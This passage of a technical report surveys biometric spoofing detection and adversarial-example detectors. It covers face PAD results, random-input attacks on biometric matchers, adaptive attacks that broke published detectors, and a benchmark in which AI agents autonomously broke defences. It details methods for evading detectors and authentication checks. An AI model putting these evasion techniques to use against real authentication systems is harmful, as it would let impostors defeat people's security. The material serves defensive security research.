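With the smaller collection, SLIP again had the lowest error on masks and replays, but its error on prints was slightly higher, at 31.29% against 30.85%. So it generalised better than these two rivals, though a detector that errs on more than a quarter of printed photographs would be useless in a bank.

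The results depend on the type of test and on which methods are compared. The table below gives the best figure for each approach from the two papers by Huang and colleagues and from *CPG-PAD* (2026), a two-class detector. Each figure is the average of the missed-attack and false-alarm rates.

| Test | Best one-class | Best two-class |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar types of fake, same dataset (OULU-NPU, first test) | 14.58% | 0.00% |
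| Prints and screens, new dataset (CASIA-MFSD) | 21.66% | 2.67% |
| Prints and screens, new dataset (OULU-NPU) | 21.92% | 2.25% |
| Masks held out (3DMAD) | 1.17% | 0.22% |
| Masks held out (HKBU-MARs) | 5.55% | 8.75% |
| Masks held out (CASIA-SURF) | 10.61% | 33.54% |

Training on fakes gives a detector a large advantage when it is tested on familiar kinds. The second and third rows also show how quickly a comparison can become outdated. Huang and colleagues describe ssFDANet as competitive with two-class detectors, which was true for the seven they chose, whose errors ranged from about 19% to 30%. Their list left out BUDoPT, a two-class detector from 2024 that had errors of 5.33% and 5.94% on the same two tests.

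One-class detectors clearly won on two of the three mask datasets, but the two-class detectors they beat had seen only prints and screens, and the newest dated from 2022. More recent two-class detectors train on many more types of fake. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* trained a detector on all but one of the attack types in SiW-Mv2, tested it on the remaining type, and repeated this for each type. The average error was 3.36%, though it varied considerably between types. This result weakens the argument that a detector trained on fakes can recognise only those fakes. It does not prove that two-class detectors now handle new attacks better, because the held-out attacks came from the same collection as the training data, whereas SLIP's test on masks used entirely separate datasets, so both the attacks and the recording conditions were new.

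The one-class idea may work best as part of a detector that also learns from attacks. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) scores a face by its distance from a learned point that represents live faces. Training moves live faces to within about 0.5 of that point and fakes beyond about 1.6, where the maximum distance is 2. In a standard test that trains on three datasets and tests on a fourth, DINOFAS had an average error of 9.09%, compared with an average of 21.9% across SLIP's four results.

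Even the one-class results depend on some knowledge of attacks. Both of Huang and colleagues' papers set the threshold with Youden's index, which finds the best balance between catching attacks and passing genuine faces. Calculating it requires labelled examples of both, so a developer with no examples of attacks could not set the threshold this way. *Diff-IrisPAD* set its threshold using only genuine images, which probably explains part of its worse result.

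Fakes that cover only part of the face are also hard to catch. When Huang and colleagues trained SLIP on live faces and tested it on attacks from the same dataset, its error was 3.86% for full silicone masks, 7.02% for paper glasses and 19.77% for small printed eye coverings. With the eye coverings, most of the picture is a real face, so most of it looks normal.

### Random inputs and the size of the acceptance region

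Masks and prints resemble faces, so they lie fairly close to genuine inputs. An attacker who can bypass the sensor can choose from a much wider range of inputs. In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) studied a simple injection attack in which the attacker sends random numbers without trying to imitate anyone. The attacker knows the victim's username, the length of the feature vector and the range of each feature, but has no data from the victim or anyone else.

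For their matchers, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate classifier f for each user, using that user's vectors as positive examples and other people's as negative ones. The classifier accepts or rejects each new vector without using the similarity scores described at the start.

With every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible vectors fill an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. The acceptance region is

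A = {x in [0, 1]ⁿ : f(x) = accept},

and a vector drawn uniformly from the cube lands in A with probability equal to A's volume. The false acceptance rate, which Zhao and colleagues call the false positive rate, is also a probability of acceptance, but over vectors that come from other people. The two need not agree, because other people's vectors occupy only a small part of the cube.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature. Suppose the user's values all lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it. A classifier with a boundary at 0.5 makes no errors on people but accepts half of all random numbers.

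This problem can persist with hundreds of features, even though a random vector then has practically no chance of resembling the user. If the user's values cover a fraction c of the range of each of n features, the box around them has volume cⁿ. For c = ½ and n = 512, that is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. In their face data, Zhao and colleagues measured an average volume of 5.8 × 10⁻⁹⁸ for the user's own region and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for the other people's.

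But almost all of the cube is empty of training data, and training penalises a classifier only for mistakes on that data, so the classifier can assign the empty space to either side. A linear classifier, for example, divides the whole cube with a flat boundary, so the side it accepts extends far beyond the user's own inputs. Adding features shrinks the region the user occupies but not the region the classifier accepts.

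Zhao and colleagues rebuilt authentication systems from published research for gait, touchscreen swipes, faces and voices, and trained four kinds of classifier for each. They then submitted a million random vectors to each user's classifier and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the average share of random vectors accepted was higher than the equal error rate. The results for faces, with 100 users and 512 features, were the most striking. The last two columns show the effect of a defence described below.

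| Face classifier | False acceptance rate | Random vectors accepted | False acceptance rate, with defence | Random vectors accepted, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 5% | 15% | 6.5% | 11% |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | 4% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Random forest | 3% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 6.5% | 4% |

The random forest, which pools the votes of 100 decision trees, has the lowest false acceptance rate of the four classifiers. But at its average acceptance rate of 78% for attack inputs, an attacker would need fewer than two tries on average. The other classifiers in the table used the same faces and features, so the danger depends heavily on how each kind of classifier labels regions where it has no training data.

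Some users are also much more exposed than the average suggests. The random forest for voices accepted only 1% of random vectors on average, but it accepted nearly all of them for one user, whose equal error rate was about 10%. An attacker with a list of usernames could look for such users. Where the rate is 1%, an attacker would need about a hundred tries, which a service could notice by monitoring repeated attempts.

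To find out what makes a user vulnerable, Zhao and colleagues generated artificial data for 50 users with 50 features each. When they increased the variation in one user's features, that user's acceptance region grew to fill nearly the whole feature space, while the ordinary error rates rose only slightly. When they increased the variation among the other users instead, that user's region shrank because the negative examples covered more of the space. Increasing the number of users from 25 to 150 made little difference.

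Raising the threshold does not reliably stop the attack. It worked for random forests, perhaps because the trees classify regions with no training data differently and rarely all vote to accept. For the SVMs and some of the neural networks, the share of random vectors accepted hardly changed as the threshold rose, so a stricter setting would reject genuine users without stopping the attack.

An attacker who cannot submit feature vectors may still be able to submit raw data. Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 images of random coloured pixels and ran them through the face feature extractor. The linear SVM accepted 12% of them, the Gaussian-kernel SVM 9%, and the random forest 2%. The Gaussian-kernel SVM had accepted only 1% of random feature vectors, so a test on those alone would have missed this weakness. The extractor maps all the noise images into a tiny region of the feature space,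 away from every user's own region, where the classifiers had no training data.

### Shrinking the region

The defence puts negative examples in the empty space. For each user, Zhao and colleagues created as many artificial vectors as there were genuine ones and labelled them as negative. If μ_i is the user's average for feature i, and μ_i is below 0.5, they drew the artificial value from a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters

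α_i = |0.5 − μ_i| + 0.5 and β_i = 0.5.

For a higher μ_i, they used the mirror image. This favours values near the ends of the range, particularly the end further from the user's average, so most of the artificial vectors lie well away from the user's own.

As the table shows, the random forest for faces went from accepting 78% of random vectors to almost none, with no change in its false acceptance rate. The false acceptance rate stayed the same or improved in 13 of the 16 combinations. The largest increase was from 32.5% to 37.5%, for a neural network on swipes.

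The linear SVM still accepted 11% of random vectors for faces, against a false acceptance rate of 6.5%, and 6% for voices, against 3%, although Zhao and colleagues write that the success rate of random vectors was now below the false acceptance rate in every case. Some excess is expected because a flat boundary cannot enclose a user's samples, whatever the training data.

The artificial vectors did little against noise images because they almost never fell in the tiny region where those images' features lie. Zhao and colleagues therefore added features extracted from noise images to the negative examples. With both kinds of noise in training, every face and swipe classifier they tested accepted at most 3% of random raw inputs.

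Noise works as training data here because the attack consists of random vectors, which random training examples closely resemble. It failed as a stand-in for spoofs in Huang and colleagues' experiment because a spoof resembles a live face, so training on noise does very little to help the classifier place the boundary.

A matcher that uses a similarity score has less need for anomaly detection, since it accepts only vectors close enough to the enrolled one. In a small test on artificial data, a matcher based on cosine similarity accepted almost no random vectors, though its equal error rate was higher than the classifiers'. The cosine between two unrelated random directions in 512 dimensions varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The face model ArcFace has a threshold of 0.36, about eight standard deviations above 0, so a random direction has less than one chance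 in a trillion of matching.

A one-class classifier with a bounded acceptance region should resist random vectors for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues expected this of one-class classifiers that work like a similarity matcher, but left testing it to future work.

### Far from the data and close to it

An anomaly detector can stop every random input and still miss a computed one, as an example with invented data shows. Suppose a genuine input has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of the feature vector is the sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so the length is close to √100 = 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Suppose the detector flags any vector longer than 12, which includes about 0.26% of genuine vectors. This rule is also a density method, because the density of these data depends only on length.

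If an attacker draws each of the 100 features uniformly from −5 to 5, the average square is 25/3, so the vector's length is close to √(2,500/3), or about 29. The chance of a length below 12 is less than one in 10³¹. The attack can therefore be detected from the vector's length, even though each feature on its own may look only slightly unusual.

Adding a perturbation of length 1 to a typical genuine vector of length 10 gives a vector of length between 9 and 11, whichever direction the attacker chooses, so it passes. If the perturbation is at right angles to the original vector, the new length is √101, or about 10.05. Lowering the threshold to 10.5 would still miss it, and would flag about 23% of genuine vectors.

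A change this small can greatly affect the matcher's score. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, and the weight vector has length 1, a change of this size in the direction of the weights raises the score by one standard deviation of its normal variation. Neural networks can be far more sensitive, as the perturbed faces that defeated ArcFace showed. An adaptive attacker would add the condition ‖x + r‖ ≤ 12 to the search for a perturbation r, but in this example the condition would rule out almost nothing.

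The rule also wrongly accepts the vector of all zeros, where the density is highest, although genuine vectors almost never have a length near 0. A second rule that flags lengths below 8 fixes this while flagging only about another 0.2% of genuine users.

Anomaly detection can therefore reject inputs far from genuine data, which an ordinary classifier may accept. Such inputs make up nearly all of the space. It cannot catch an altered input that remains typical in the features it measures. Choosing different features may help if the perturbation disturbs them. FraudWhistler, a detector of perturbed speech discussed later, applies a one-class classifier to features chosen this way. But a developer cannot tell from genuine data alone which features a perturbation will disturb.

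### When genuine inputs change

An anomaly detector's false alarm rate is reliable only while genuine inputs resemble its training data. In the same invented example, suppose a new sensor makes every feature vary by 20% more. The typical length rises from 10 to 12, and the detector flags about 48% of genuine users, up from 0.26%. If the sensor instead adds 0.5 to every feature, the detector flags about 14%. Neither change is an attack, but both move inputs much further than the perturbation of length 1 that passed.

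OULU-NPU's first test is a real example, because it changes the lighting and background between training and testing. ssFDANet flagged 29.17% of genuine faces in this test, although Huang and colleagues had designed it to ignore such changes. None of the six two-class detectors in the comparison flagged more than 2.9%, presumably because they had also been trained on fakes recorded in the same rooms and so did not treat a change of lighting as a sign of an attack. But two-class detectors are not immune, as the smart-glass study showed.

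Training on more varied genuine data can help. *Use of in-the-wild images for anomaly detection in face anti-spoofing* (2020) reports that adding ordinary photographs of faces to a reconstruction detector's training data made it better at separating live faces from fakes on an unfamiliar dataset. Such photographs are easy to obtain, which is an advantage of training without fakes. But a detector trained to treat a wide range of cameras, lighting and compression settings as normal may also treat some of the marks left by fakes as normal, so more variety may not always improve it.

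Another approach fits the detector to each user. *Client-specific anomaly detection for face presentation attack detection* (2020) proposes one-class classifiers trained on a single person's genuine data, with individual thresholds, and reports better results on unseen attacks than earlier methods across three datasets. A personal model only has to cover one person's normal variation, so the region it accepts as genuine can be smaller. But it has less training data and is more likely to reject the user after a change such as a new beard, glasses or phone. None of the face experiments above followed the same people for years, so they provide much more evidence about new cameras and rooms than about ageing.

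A service could keep up with gradual changes in a user by retraining the detector on recently accepted inputs. This reduces false alarms, but it also lets an attacker influence the training. Zhao and colleagues point out, without testing it, that someone who slowly made a user's training data more varied would enlarge that user's acceptance region. If the attacker could get random noise labelled as genuine, the region might grow to cover nearly the whole space. A service can limit this risk by learning from new inputs only after the user has also passed another check, such as a password.

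## The 2017 break of ten detectors and the 2022 hardness proof

An anomaly detector can miss a small computed perturbation because the altered input is still typical of genuine data. Researchers have therefore built detectors specifically for adversarial examples, mostly to protect image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors from seven recent papers and defeated them all. A theorem from 2022 suggests that other detectors will face the same difficulty, because for small perturbations, detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

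An attacker can use gradients to raise a classifier's class score in much the same way as a matcher's similarity score.

### Four ideas for detection

Three of the ten detectors learn from labelled adversarial examples, much as most face PAD learns from labelled fakes. One adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier. The other two are separate networks, one taking the image as input and the other taking the values in the classifier's inner layers.

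Three more detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much their weights vary across the training images, from most to least. The first flags images with unusual weight on the last patterns. The second gives the classifier only the first few patterns, so changes to the rest have no effect. The third applies PCA to the classifier's inner layers and trains linear SVMs on the result.

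Two detectors compare distributions. One tests whether a batch of images could have come from the same distribution as genuine images. The other is a density method like those in the previous section, but applied to the classifier's last hidden layer instead of the image.

The final two detectors disturb the classifier's calculation in the hope that this will change the class of an adversarial example but not that of a genuine image. One switches off a random half of a layer's neurons (dropout) and measures how much the output varies over 30 runs. The other blurs the image by averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels.

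Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They started with a static attacker, then tried an adaptive attacker with full access to the detector. Where the second attacker succeeded, they also tried an adaptive attacker who knew the detector's design and training method but did not have the trained detector.

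### Adding the detector to the attacker's objective

The static attack looks for an altered image x′ close to the original x that the classifier puts in a class t of the attacker's choice. It solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ).

Z_i is the classifier's raw score for class i. The loss ℓ falls as the score for class t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once t's score is higher by κ. A larger κ makes the classifier more confident in its mistake. The constant c balances the loss against the size of the change, and the attacker finds a good value by trial and error.

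An adaptive attacker needs an objective that also includes the detector. For the detector that is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged the two models into one. If Z_D is the detector's raw score, positive when it flags an image, the merged model G has the ten ordinary classes plus an eleventh:

G_i(x) = Z_i(x) for i ≤ 10, and G₁₁(x) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max Z_i(x).

If the highest class score is 8, a Z_D of 0.5 makes the eleventh score 12 and G labels the image adversarial, while a Z_D of −0.5 makes it 4 and G chooses the ordinary class. An image that G puts in class t has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so the attacker can run the original attack on G unchanged. Multiplying by the highest class score keeps the detector's contribution on a similar scale to the other scores. Without this scaling, no value of c may work well.

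A simpler method adds a penalty for detection to the loss. For a matcher with score s and threshold τ, and a detector with score d and threshold τ_d, it would be

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · [max(τ − s(x′), 0) + max(τ_d − d(x′), 0)].

Each term in the brackets is zero once x′ reaches the corresponding threshold. This is the attack on a face detector from the section on face PAD, with its two conditions rewritten as penalties that gradient descent can reduce. FraudWhistler also reports an adaptive test of its own speech detector.

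### How much harder the detectors made the attack

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it left the detector no better than random guessing, even when the defender could flag up to half of all genuine images. This was a demanding standard, because a real defender would want to flag well under 1%. Every detector failed, so they are best compared by how much each increased the average perturbation an attack needed, relative to having no detector.

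| Detector | Increase on MNIST | Increase on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | 10% | 8% |
| Separate network on the image | 11% | 24% |
| Separate network on inner layers | Not tested | 34% |
| PCA, weight on last patterns | 0% | 0% |
| PCA, first patterns only | 0% | 0% |
| PCA on inner layers | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison of whole batches | 0% | 0% |
| Density in last hidden layer | 85% | 0% |
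| Dropout | 85% | 95% |
| Blurring | 0% | 0% |

The detector that ran a separate network on the image caught 98% of adversarial examples from the static attack but none from the attack that used the merged objective. The second attack succeeded every time on MNIST, and the average length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. A developer who ran only the static test would have wrongly reported that the detector worked very well.

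The network on the inner layers had looked even better, catching 99% of examples from two older, simpler attacks. Against the stronger static attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of genuine images, even after Carlini and Wagner retrained it on that attack. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who wasn't trying to evade them.

The density detector seemed to work on MNIST. The attacker had to add a penalty that was zero only when x′ looked more typical than half of the training images, and the average perturbation grew to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10 the detector was useless even against a static attacker, because 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the original photographs.

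Dropout was the only detector that made a large difference on both datasets. The merged objective failed against it because no value of c worked. Carlini and Wagner instead fixed several random choices of which neurons to switch off, treated each as a separate network, and minimised the sum of the losses. The resulting images fooled nearly every random version of the classifier, so its output hardly varied and the detector passed them. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had to be 95% larger, but its length was still only about 0.33. That is a typical change of one or two steps on the 0-to-255 scale for each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture.

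One PCA detector relied on a quirk of MNIST, whose images almost always have blank edges. The last principal components therefore consist mainly of edge pixels, which the static attack happened to change slightly. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the edges unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have no blank edges, and on them the detector could not tell genuine images from altered ones. Face detectors that relied on the visible edges of a printed photo had a similar weakness.

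Keeping the trained detector secret did not help much. For the dropout detector, Carlini and Wagner designed images to fool a copy trained on different data, and 90% of them also fooled the real detector. Increasing the average perturbation by another 15% raised the success rate to 98%.

### When the gradients are useless

These attacks need gradients, and a defence can make gradients useless without making the model any more robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven depended on this effect. They completely circumvented six of these and partly circumvented the seventh. Two of their techniques are now standard.

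The first deals with steps that have no useful gradient, such as rounding. Suppose a system rounds a feature to the nearest tenth before scoring it, so that the score is s(x) = 3 · round(x). At x = 0.52 the score is 1.5, and small changes in x don't alter it. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show an attacker which way to change x. But rounding changes x very little, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding left x unchanged. This substitute gradient is 3, which correctly indicates that raising x far enough will raise the score. At x = 0.56 the rounded value becomes 0.6 and the score jumps to 1.8.

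In general, if g is the awkward step, f is the rest of the model, and g(x) ≈ x, the attacker uses

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

The attacker still runs the real g to compute the output and replaces it only when working backwards to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If g changes the input a lot, the attacker can substitute another smooth function that approximates it. Replacing g in both directions worked far less well and sometimes failed completely, because the attack then targets a different model from the real one.

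Randomised defences need a different technique. If the system makes a random choice r at each run, such as which neurons to switch off or how to crop the picture, a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages over many runs:

∇E[f_r(x)] = E[∇f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f_{r_j}(x).

This technique, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), finds perturbations that work for most random choices. The 2017 attack on dropout had used much the same idea. Averaging makes each step take about n times as much computation, but the attacker normally does this work on their own computer before submitting anything.

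A failed attack can therefore mean either that a detector is strong or that its gradients are misleading. Athalye and colleagues list several ways to tell which. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the picture entirely. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the attack needs more work before its failure can count as evidence that the detector is strong.

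### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 the developers of nearly all new defences tested them against adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, including some detectors, and circumvented them all (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Most of the defences added no robustness, although the attacks did not always reduce accuracy to zero.

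The new attacks used only known tools and were simpler than the developers' own attacks. Developers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had chosen a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect minimum might not have fooled the system. This mistake is easy to make when combining many penalties, so Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest loss that covers the whole defence.

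One of their methods was particularly effective against detectors. The attacker picks a genuine image x* from another class and alters x until its values at some inner layer match those of x*. A detector that uses those values then has little basis for telling the altered image from a genuine one. Matchers compare feature vectors, so the equivalent attack on authentication would make an impostor's picture produce nearly the same vector as a real picture of the victim. A detector that uses only that vector could not flag the impostor's picture without also flagging the victim's.

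Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each needs tailoring to its target. They also noted that breaking a defence does not prove its idea worthless. A better detector based on the same idea might still work.

### From a detector at ε to a classifier at ε/2

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to doubt that such a detector is easy to find. The theorem treats a classifier and its detector as one function f, whose output is either a class or a flag, written ⊥. For an image x of true class y, f is robust with detection at distance ε if

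f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is y or ⊥ for every x̂ with dist(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

An ordinary classifier h cannot flag inputs, so to be robust at the same distance it must give the right class, h(x̂) = y, for every such x̂. That looks much harder, because h must recover the original image's class from the altered version.

The theorem says that anyone who has f can build an h that is robust at ε/2 on every image where f is robust with detection at ε. Given a possibly altered image x̂, h works as follows:

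1. If f(x̂) is a class, output that class.
2. If f flags x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f does not flag, and output the class f gives it.
3. If there is no such input, output a random class.

To see why this works, take an image x on which f is robust with detection at ε, and let the attacker move it to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If f gives x̂ a class, that class must be y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If f flags x̂, the search finds some unflagged x′ with dist(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2. By the triangle inequality,

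dist(x, x′) ≤ dist(x, x̂) + dist(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So f must either classify x′ as y or flag it, and the search has ruled out a flag. The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f does not flag it. The output is therefore always y.

The same reasoning appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a code can detect a given number of errors in a message, a decoder can correct half that number by choosing the nearest valid message.

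Conversely, a classifier h that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector. The detector flags x̂ if h assigns a different class to any input within ε/2 of it. It passes an unaltered x, since h assigns class y to every input within ε/2 of x. Suppose it also passed an altered x̂, up to ε away from x, with a wrong class. Then h would assign that wrong class to every input within ε/2 of x̂. But the midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, and h assigns it class y, a contradiction.

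Tramèr states both results for any measure of distance, but the converse requires the midpoint to exist. It exists for ordinary lengths, but may not when distance is the number of changed pixels, because an odd number of pixels can't be split evenly.

Searching every input near x̂ is usually infeasible. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and even if each could only go up, go down or stay the same, there would be about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ candidates. Gradient descent might find an unflagged one, but its failure would not prove that none exists. The theorem therefore does not provide a practical classifier.

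It can still cast doubt on a detector, because h needs no more training data than f. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. The best-tested way to build a robust classifier is adversarial training, in which developers train it to give altered images their correct class. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained this way can reach 100% accuracy on altered versions of its training images, but it does much worse on altered versions of new ones. If more computing power can't fix that, even an impractical classifier with very high robustness would be surprising. Nobody has proved that it can't, so this part of the argument rests on a judgment about the evidence.

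### What fourteen published detectors implied

Tramèr turned the theorem into a check on published claims. One paper from 2021 described a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of attacks at distance 4 while flagging at most 20% of genuine images. The classifier itself made 5% errors. Even if these errors never overlapped, the system would be right on at least

100% − 19% − 20% − 5% = 56%

of images. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at distance 2. The best one known at the time had 10%. For MNIST, the same paper made a claim about attacks at distance 8.9, which is further than the average digit is from the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often just swap in a genuine image of another digit, which no detector could recognise as altered.

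Of the 14 detector papers Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier better than any then known. He describes the implied classifiers as far better, which is true of most but not all. One detector implied 75% accuracy where the best classifier had 30%, but another implied 43% against 36%, and a third 7% against 5%. The true gaps could be larger, because the calculation assumes that errors never overlap and so gives minimum figures. Tramèr read the papers' results as claims about every attack within the budget, though most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks.

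Passing the check does not show that a detector works. One of the two detectors that passed had a claimed accuracy of 66%, below the best classifier's 79%, and Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it in 2020.

Defences with a mathematical guarantee can be compared more reliably, because weak attacks cannot inflate their figures. The best guaranteed classifier in Tramèr's comparison was right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255. A guaranteed detector achieved 37% at 8/255. The detector therefore withstood changes twice as large with nearly the same accuracy.

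### The same argument for one-to-one verification

Tramèr's theorem is about classifiers that choose among classes, where flagging an image is different from assigning it the wrong class. In one-to-one verification, a flag and a non-match both deny entry. The version below for verification is this report's derivation, not Tramèr's.

Let A be the acceptance region of the matcher and detector together for one user. Suppose that A contains the genuine input x, and that no change of size ε or less can move an impostor's input z into A. Now build a more generous system that accepts any input within ε/2 of A:

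A′ = {v : dist(v, a) ≤ ε/2 for some a in A}.

This system accepts x even after a change of up to ε/2, because the altered input is within ε/2 of x, which is in A. It also rejects z after any change of up to ε/2. If it accepted some altered version z′, there would be a point a in A with dist(z′, a) ≤ ε/2, and the triangle inequality would give dist(z, a) ≤ ε. That contradicts the assumption that no point of A is within ε of z.

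In a one-dimensional example, A runs from −1 to 1, the genuine sample is at 0, an impostor's sample is at 10, and ε = 8. The original system is secure against changes of up to 8, because the impostor can only get down to 2, which is just outside A. But it refuses the genuine user after any change larger than 1. The enlarged region runs from −5 to 5. A change of up to 4 leaves the genuine sample between −4 and 4, where the system accepts it, and brings the impostor's sample only down to 6, where the system refuses it.

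The converse shrinks the region by accepting an input only if every point within ε/2 of it lies in A′. On the line, this shrinks the interval from [−5, 5] back to [−1, 1].

The argument applies to each input separately, so it also covers systems that make errors. Suppose the original system refuses 2% of genuine inputs, and an attacker with budget ε could make it accept 5% of impostors' inputs. An attacker with budget ε/2 could then make the enlarged system refuse at most 2% of genuine inputs, or accept at most 5% of impostors' inputs.

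The halving is unnecessary for impersonation alone, because the matcher and detector together already form a single system that accepts or refuses inputs and resists impostors at the full ε. Splitting the job in two may make that system easier to train or update, but a single model could in principle have the same acceptance region. The enlarged system adds tolerance of changes to the genuine user's input.

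Current face matchers tolerate very little perturbation, as the perturbed faces that defeated ArcFace show. A detector that stopped impersonation with perturbations twice that size, and still passed genuine users, would imply the existence of a face matcher that recognised people despite the original perturbations. This is a reason to examine claims about such a detector closely, but it doesn't refute them, because the matcher might be infeasible to run.

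Variation among the user's own samples sets a further limit. If they ranged from −4 to 4 on the line, the one at 4 would be only 6 away from the impostor, and no system could accept all of them and still resist the impostor at ε = 8.

### What the theorem does not rule out

Both versions of the theorem concern changes of limited size to an existing input. A silicone mask or cloned voice is not a slightly altered recording of the impostor, and it may carry large, consistent traces of how it was made. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that a detector can learn those traces. Detectors also have difficulty generalising to new masks and cameras, but that is a separate problem.

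The hardness proof also doesn't cover patches, such as printed stickers or patterned glasses, which can change a small area by any amount. The natural measure of a patch is its area, but Tramèr points out that this measure violates the triangle inequality. Two stickers in opposite corners are each small, but a single patch that covers both covers nearly the whole picture.

The theorem also concerns the worst case. A detector fails at ε if even one bad input exists within that distance, however long it would take to find. A real attacker may see only "accepted" or "refused", get five attempts, and have to hold the input up to a camera. A detector that could not stop a white-box attacker might still make an attack under these limits impractical.

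But an attacker may also have more freedom than the theorem assumes. If nobody looks at the picture, an attacker who injects it can make much larger changes, limited only by the matcher and the detector.

### Automated attacks and newer detectors

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested how well AI agents can carry out this kind of attack on their own, which bears on the 2020 claim that nobody can automate it. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 51 working implementations of published defences, including detectors. They added 24 versions of known defences from a training course, rewritten with code that is much easier to follow. The agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within that budget. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level, a less demanding standard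 than the 2017 study's.

The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has the most recent scores:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many of the published defences. Breaking more than a third of those defences without human help is a considerable exception to the 2020 claim. These scores date from 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

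The defences that the agents failed to break were not necessarily robust. In the preprint, Carlini and colleagues followed one agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, through the stages of an attack. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. More than half of the failures came before the agent had a usable gradient, and none of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library. Old code gives little protection, because a patient person or a better agent can rewrite it. The attacks cost only about $0.50 to $4 per defence.

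Researchers continue to propose new detectors. *USAD* (2026) describes one that compares statistics of a set of inputs with those of ordinary images. To test it, the developers gave an attacker full access and maximised

Σ L(f(x_i + r_i), y_i) − STAT, with no value in any r_i larger than ε,

where L measures how badly the classifier does on each image and STAT is the detector's own measure of suspicion. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one neural network to another, also includes attacks that target the classifier and detector together. These are the right kind of test, but most of the thirteen defences that fell in 2020 had passed their developers' adaptive tests as well.

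No detector of adversarial examples from 2025 or 2026 appears to have withstood a published attack by independent researchers, though some may not have faced one yet. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews existing defences and finds that adversarial training remains effective in tests, but scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. It finds no defence that is robust in practice, offers guarantees and scales.

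## FraudWhistler, a detector of perturbed speech

Most of the broken detectors in the previous section protected image classifiers. FraudWhistler (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) protects a voice matcher against the same kind of attack, in which an impostor adds a small computed perturbation to a recording of their own voice so that the matcher accepts it as the victim's. The detector distorts every recording in several ways, runs the matcher on the distorted copies, and flags the recording if its score changes too much. In the paper's tests, it stopped almost every static attack but also rejected about one genuine recording in 18. An adaptive attacker could still succeed most of the time by making the perturbation louder.

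### Why a perturbed recording should have an unstable score

When the enrolled user speaks, many features of the voice, such as its pitch and resonances, support the match and recur over several seconds. Noise or compression damages some of them, so the score falls a little. An impostor's recording has few of those features. It scores high because of a perturbation that the attacker has fitted to one exact waveform, so disturbing the waveform can undo most of the effect.

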